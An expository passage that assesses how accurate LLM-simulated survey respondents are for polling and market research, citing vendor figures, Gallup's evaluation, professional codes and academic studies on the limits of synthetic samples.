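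Simile, the company that grew out of Park's digital twins, raised another $200 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion, as Dina (2026) reports in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*. Its launch statement, *The Simulation Company*, opens with "Pilots don't train with real passengers" and offers customers a preview of their decisions' effects. A flight simulator is useful because it responds to the controls as the aircraft would, and engineers check this against measurements from real flights. A customer who wants to preview a price rise needs the same kind of evidence that simulated people respond as real people would.

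Simile's website describes a panel based on Gallup's survey respondents as "empirically validated". Gallup, which is testing the method independently, is more careful. In *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, Marlar and Ritter explain that the agents were built from in-depth interviews with about 1,000 members of Gallup's panel. They report that, for the general population, the simulated answers were close enough to the human ones "to warrant continued exploration", particularly on topics from the interviews, but they give no accuracy figures. Gallup still plans to measure how quickly accuracy falls as questions move away from the interviews and as the agents get out of date.

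Gallup won't use simulated answers for its published estimates. It sees possible uses in refining research questions and testing questionnaires, which fits the rule. It also suggests modelling hard-to-reach groups, which is riskier because there are few real answers from those groups to check the simulated ones against.

StatSocial, another seller of digital twins, does publish accuracy figures. Its *How Accurate Are AI Surveys?* reports an average error of 3.3 points on "core" surveys, which cover subjects such as shopping, sports and health, but also that only 48 percent of all its validated surveys had an error below 5 points. A buyer with a new question can't assume that the average error for core surveys will apply to it.

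Professional bodies for pollsters have mostly concentrated on disclosure. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) now says that members shouldn't use words such as "poll" and "survey" for data created by AI. Members must explain how they generated any simulated answers, report the number of human answers, and disclose whether any respondents weren't human. ESOMAR, which represents market researchers, added rules on synthetic data and personas to its own code in 2025, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *ESOMAR announces major update to the ICC/ESOMAR International Code*. Under rules like these, readers of the Axios article would have known that the figure came from a simulation, but not how accurate it was.

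Some organisations have gone further. Deane (2026), in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*, states that Pew doesn't use AI to create or model public opinion. *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) explains why FiftyPlusOne, a website that averages polls, leaves out synthetic ones. This makes good statistical sense. Averaging works because different polls make partly different errors, but simulations that run on the same few models are likely to share errors. A model trained on published polls would also add their results to the average a second time.

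### Market research

A company comparing ten ideas for a toothpaste needs only a ranking. The evidence for this use is fairly encouraging. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a study by Colgate-Palmolive and PyMC Labs that used 57 surveys in which 9,300 people rated ideas for personal-care products. The simulated consumers reached about 90 percent of the reliability of the human surveys. Like normalized accuracy, this figure is relative to human consistency. The surveys also recorded whether people said they would buy a product, which can differ from whether they do.

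A company deciding how much toothpaste to manufacture needs to know the magnitude of demand, and the evidence for simulated magnitudes is much worse. Morris and Leff's *Synthetic Sampling Report for Market Research* compared simulated answers about coffee with a nationally representative survey. The errors averaged 19.8 points across questions on awareness, usage and demand. The simulation greatly overestimated how many people drink a lot of coffee and how many buy particular brands, and was biased towards famous ones. If a fifth of consumers would buy a new product, a 20-point error could double the forecast.

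Rerunning a simulation to check it can give a company false confidence. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes a study in which Jahn, Klinke and colleagues repeated a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves. They collected three samples of people and generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The synthetic samples could become very good at reproducing their own earlier results without becoming as good at reproducing people's.

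### The case for wider use

Anthis and colleagues argue that researchers should already use simulations for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false ones. This agrees with the rule, except that they include effect sizes. They also suggest using simulations for sensitivity analysis, which checks whether a result would hold under different choices of method. A researcher could simulate fifty versions of a questionnaire, then give people the two that seem to matter most.

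They claim more broadly that simulations could eventually replace human participants in complete studies. They identify five obstacles: overly uniform answers, errors about particular groups, excessive agreeableness, humanlike answers produced by non-human processes, and poor performance in unfamiliar settings. They think all five can be addressed, because most studies had tried only a few of the available remedies and models were improving quickly.

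Later results support part of this. Anthis and colleagues expected that asking a model to predict as an expert would increasingly work better than asking it to play a participant, and Vivalt's direct forecasts with 2026 models were fairly accurate. Training on human data has also reduced errors, but more capable general models have often been no better at simulating participants.

Anthis and colleagues think complete simulated studies would be most valuable in two situations. One is research that is possible but unaffordable, for example for students or researchers in low-income countries. These researchers would also be least able to pay for the human data that could reveal an error. The other is research that is impossible with people, such as a trial of a large government policy. For this, they suggest validating parts of the simulation with smaller human studies. That would help, but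 it wouldn't be enough if the parts interact, because near a tipping point a small error in individual behaviour can completely change the group's outcome.

They also call for researchers to publicly register simulated predictions, along with forecasts by human experts, before collecting human data. The Senate forecasts came close to this. If companies did the same before each product launch or election, buyers could compare the companies' track records instead of relying on validation surveys the companies chose themselves.

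The Smallville paper gave stricter advice in 2023. It said generative agents should not replace real human input, and recommended them for early prototypes and for testing theories that would be difficult or risky to test on people. The recommendation for prototypes still fits the evidence well. The one for testing theories needs more care, because if a test is too dangerous to run on people, nobody can check the simulated result against a real one. A simulation of a panic in a crowded stadium might suggest a blocked exit that the planners had overlooked, and they could go and look at it, but they could not check a simulated number of injuries that way.
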